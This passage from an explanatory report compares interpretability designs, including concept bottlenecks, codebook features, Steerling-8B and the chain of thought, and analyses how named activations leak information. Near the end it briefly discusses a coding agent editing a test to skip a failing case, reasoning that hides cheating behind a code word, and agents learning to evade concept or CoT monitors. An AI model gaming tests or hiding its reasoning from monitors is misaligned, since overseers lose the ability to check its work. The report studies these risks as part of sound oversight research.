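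Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower use that would need less compute. Developers could train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model only on cases of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could contribute to a safety case even if it explained only a small part of the frontier model. The published tests of bridges are much simpler, covering quotation marks and colons in a four-layer model.

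For now, readable networks are more useful for testing the tools that people apply to ordinary networks. Researchers who check an SAE usually have no list of the real features to compare it with. The story model provides that list, because its real features are the directions that its neurons write to the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer and compared each real direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, the type of tool that Lindsey and colleagues used for circuit tracing, reached 0.709. This gives some support to their choice of tool, although even the transcoder recovered the real directions only approximately.

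## Training activations to carry named concepts

Researchers who make a network sparse still have to work out what its neurons and circuits mean. A developer can instead choose the meanings first, by writing a list of concepts and training the network to base its output on scores for those concepts.

### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its name. One of their models predicts how severe a patient's arthritis is. Its first part looks at an X-ray and gives each concept on the list, such as "bone spurs", a score between 0 and 1. The second part sees only these scores and predicts the severity. Training can adjust both parts together to minimize

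loss = task loss + λ × concept loss.

The task loss measures errors in the final prediction. The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from labels that people supplied, and λ sets its weight. Koh and colleagues found that models trained this way made about as many errors as ordinary networks. A doctor who disagrees with a score can change it and see how the prediction changes.

The scores may carry information that their concept names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose half of the patients with bone spurs have severe arthritis. The X-ray shows which ones, but no concept on the list describes the difference. The first part can score "bone spurs" at 0.83 for the severe cases and 0.81 for the mild ones. A person would read both scores as "bone spurs present", but the second part can use a threshold of 0.82 to predict every case correctly.

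The table compares this code with an honest score of 0.99 for every patient with bone spurs, which gives the second part no way to distinguish between those patients. Each loss is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

| Scores for "bone spurs" | Concept loss | Task loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for everyone | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
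| 0.81 or 0.83 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| 0.997 or 0.999 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Raising λ to 10 makes the code with 0.81 and 0.83 worse than honest scoring, but training can move the code to the third decimal place, where it adds almost nothing to the loss.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no concepts give:

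leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is again uncertainty in bits, y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the scores. For the patients with bone spurs, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with datasets whose concepts have nothing to do with the answer. Models that used the exact concept scores were still highly accurate. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are irrelevant.

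Rounding can't stop a model from using a whole concept for something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, because the name helps it predict "male".

Ordinary evaluations can miss leakage because it often improves predictions. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models that had similar accuracy on concepts and answers but leaked different amounts. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the answer directly from the image and didn't need its concepts.

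### Named neurons in a language model

No list of concepts is complete enough to predict every next word, so language models with a concept bottleneck usually have a second channel, without named concepts, that bypasses it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for task information to reach the prediction.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added two parallel layers after the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The concept layer has one neuron for each named concept, while the other layer's neurons are unnamed. A linear map predicts the next token from both layers. For news articles, the only named concepts were world, sport, business and technology, so everything else the model needed to write an article had to go through the unnamed layer.

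The linear map could also get the topic from the unnamed layer and ignore the named neurons. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier's predictions equally likely for every concept. They then set one named neuron to a high value and checked whether the model wrote about that neuron's topic. The extra training raised the success rate from 52% to 85% for news, and from 21% to 76% for a dataset with 14 categories.

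The named neurons detected the topic of a text almost as accurately without the extra training as with it (94.2% versus 94.4% for news). A neuron can therefore accurately detect the topic it is named for and still have little influence on what the model writes.

The classifier was linear, so the unnamed layer may have kept the topic in a form that only a more flexible probe could detect. The model's text was also less fluent on some datasets. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama 3 8B to measure the text's perplexity, which was 18.3 for news and 13.0 for Yelp reviews, compared with 12.5 and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. They consider such differences minor because broken text can score around 500.

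### Activations from a fixed list

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) restricted activations inside the network. Each restricted part has a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The network compares an activation with every code and replaces the activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it in direction.

Suppose k is 1 and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The activations (0.81, 0.1) and (0.83, 0.1) both become (1, 0), so the second decimal place can't carry information. With 10,000 codes, each choice of code holds at most about 13 bits, a little less than a token of text.

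The researchers tested this on number sequences generated by a simple machine with 100 states. Some codes identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers swapped in the codes for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. But this model used only one code at a time, and just 63.7% of its moves were valid, compared with 96.8% for the unrestricted model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the rate to 95.8%, but left many more codes to interpret for each activation.

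Their largest language model had 410 million parameters. With eight codes for each attention head, its next-token accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, even though the feed-forward networks were unrestricted. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that how the method behaves at larger scales is still an open question.

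The codes also have no names, so researchers have to guess each code's meaning afterwards, as they do with an SAE's features. A code that appears around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" might represent fire, but nothing in the training requires it to.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is the largest attempt to train a language model with named concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. All the results below are the company's own.

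An annotator model first labeled the training text with 33,732 concepts, mostly topics. Steerling's layers then compute a vector h for each token in the usual way, and a concept module after the last layer splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, û is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. A linear map turns the total into scores for the next token, so each score is the sum of the three parts' contributions.

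This breakdown is exact because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so it would be exact even if the names were meaningless. The names get their meaning from training, which rewards the model for predicting the labels and penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops ε at random so that the model relies on it less. To limit leakage, training replaces many of the model's concept scores with the true labels at first, then gradually fewer.

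The labels apply to whole passages, which leaves room for leakage. If a concept has the score pₜ at token t, the training program calculates the score for the passage as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three tokens that each score 0.5 give 0.875, but so do three tokens that score 0.875, 0 and 0. Both patterns have the same concept loss, so the model can encode other information in the choice between them.

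Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 89.3% of Steerling's token scores after instruction tuning, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. For example, the named concepts might contribute 2 to the score for "Paris", the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1. The company's measure would then be (2 + 6) / 9, or 89%, though the named concepts contributed only 2 / 9, or 22%.

The remainder, ε, also matters to performance. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without it, and kept it because leaving it out reduced capability too much. Removing ε from the finished model, however, had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

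The concept module also comes after all the transformer layers and has only about 4% of the parameters. Its concepts describe the result of each forward pass but not the steps that led to it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

A steering test suggests that the earlier layers didn't always use the named directions. The researchers added a concept's direction to the pretrained model's activations. For roughly a third of the concepts they tried, the concept's score stayed near zero however strongly they added it. Further training on such changes raised steering's combined score for expressing the concept and writing well to 1.148 out of 2, about the same as the 1.156 that the pretrained model reached when the researchers put the concept in the prompt.

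### Do the names last?

Madsen and colleagues measured Steerling's concepts after pretraining, after a shorter second stage with more math and code, and after instruction tuning.

| Measure | Pretraining | Second stage | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between names and promoted words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

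The overlap had already risen sharply late in pretraining, as the model came to rely more on its own concept scores. A revised penalty brought it down in the second stage. It then nearly doubled during instruction tuning, even with the penalty still in place. The researchers suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a reply can be about something different from the user's message.

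The names seem steadier. For the second measure, a language model judged whether each name fits the words that the concept's direction makes more likely. This doesn't test when the concept is active or what else its score conveys, so names could continue to do well on this measure while leakage increased.

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but behind LLaDA 8B (61.8%), another diffusion model, which used about twice the compute. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA. The models also differ in training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module. Guide Labs also trained much smaller models with and without the module, and reports that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction didn't grow with scale.

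### Text as a bottleneck

The chain of thought is a natural bottleneck. Each token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot carry extra information in small numerical differences, and information from later layers can return to the first layer only through these tokens. Codebook features are the closest equivalent inside the network, but their symbols start without meanings.

Pretraining rewards a language model for using words with their ordinary meanings, because using "delete" as people do helps it predict human text. In a concept bottleneck, a separate loss trains the activations to carry their named meanings, and the model can often do its task better by departing from those meanings.

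Words can also be combined into sentences, so the coding agent in the earlier example could write that it would change a test to skip the failing case. A list of active topics might include "software testing" and "cheating", but those could be active while the agent read an article about someone else's cheating. To represent a plan, named activations would also have to show who intends to do what.

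Text can also leak, meaning that its words can carry information beyond their ordinary meanings, as in the earlier example of reasoning that opens with a code word for cheating. After pretraining, the training task may no longer reward the model for using words in their ordinary sense.

### Three tests for a readable design

For named activations to do in every forward pass what text does between passes, a design would have to pass three tests:

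- **The names stay true.** After each further stage of training, people label new examples. Each concept should still be active on the right ones, and its exact score should reveal nothing else about the output.
- **Little happens outside the names.** Researchers remove everything unnamed and check how much of the model's ability is left.
- **Performance stays competitive.** The model does about as well as one trained with the same data and compute but without the restriction.

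The table applies these tests to each design, with the chain of thought for comparison.

| Design | Largest language model | Names stay true | Little outside the names | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck | – | No, exact scores can leak | Yes, for the final prediction | Yes, on narrow tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Not tested under further training | No | Partly, less fluent on some datasets |
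| Codebook features | 410 million | Named only after training | Partly, if most parts have codebooks | No, with few codes |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion | Mixed | No | Unclear at full size |
| Chain of thought | Frontier models | At risk in later training | No, single passes do more and more | Yes |

None of the designs passes all three tests. The original bottleneck does best on the second, but it predicted a single answer rather than open-ended text. Both 8-billion-parameter models depend on large unnamed channels. Weight-sparse transformers, which have no names built in, would fail the third test because they need too much compute.

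### Built-in names and unnamed capacity

Madsen and colleagues argue that networks have to be trained to be readable because tools applied after training have nothing definite to recover from an ordinary network. A probe can find information the network doesn't use, and an SAE loses part of each activation. Two training runs can also produce equally accurate networks that work differently inside, so researchers have to explain each one from scratch. A fixed list of concepts gives every run the same set of names and lets developers measure how much of a prediction the named concepts don't account for.

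The opposing argument is that a model will learn to use any unnamed capacity that improves its performance. This can happen without any intent to hide information, because the task loss rewards better predictions whichever route the information takes. Without extra training, the model built by Sun and colleagues often ignored its named neurons. Steerling's named and unnamed parts came to overlap more during instruction tuning, despite a penalty on overlap. Each remedy addresses only the kind of leakage its designers measured, such as information carried in extra decimal places or information that a linear classifier can find.

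Madsen and colleagues suggest using rewards based on a model's concepts to train which ones it uses to make decisions. Such rewards could make the concepts' names less reliable. If training penalized an agent whenever its "cheating" concept was active, the agent could learn to cheat using some of Steerling's 100,000 unnamed concepts, just as an agent can learn to evade a CoT monitor.

The evidence from the two largest models favors the second argument, which is a reason to treat built-in names like any other probe and check them against new labels after each stage of training. This doesn't make an ordinary network preferable, since none of its capacity is named. Steerling's training ended with supervised instruction tuning, so its names have not yet been through the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models.
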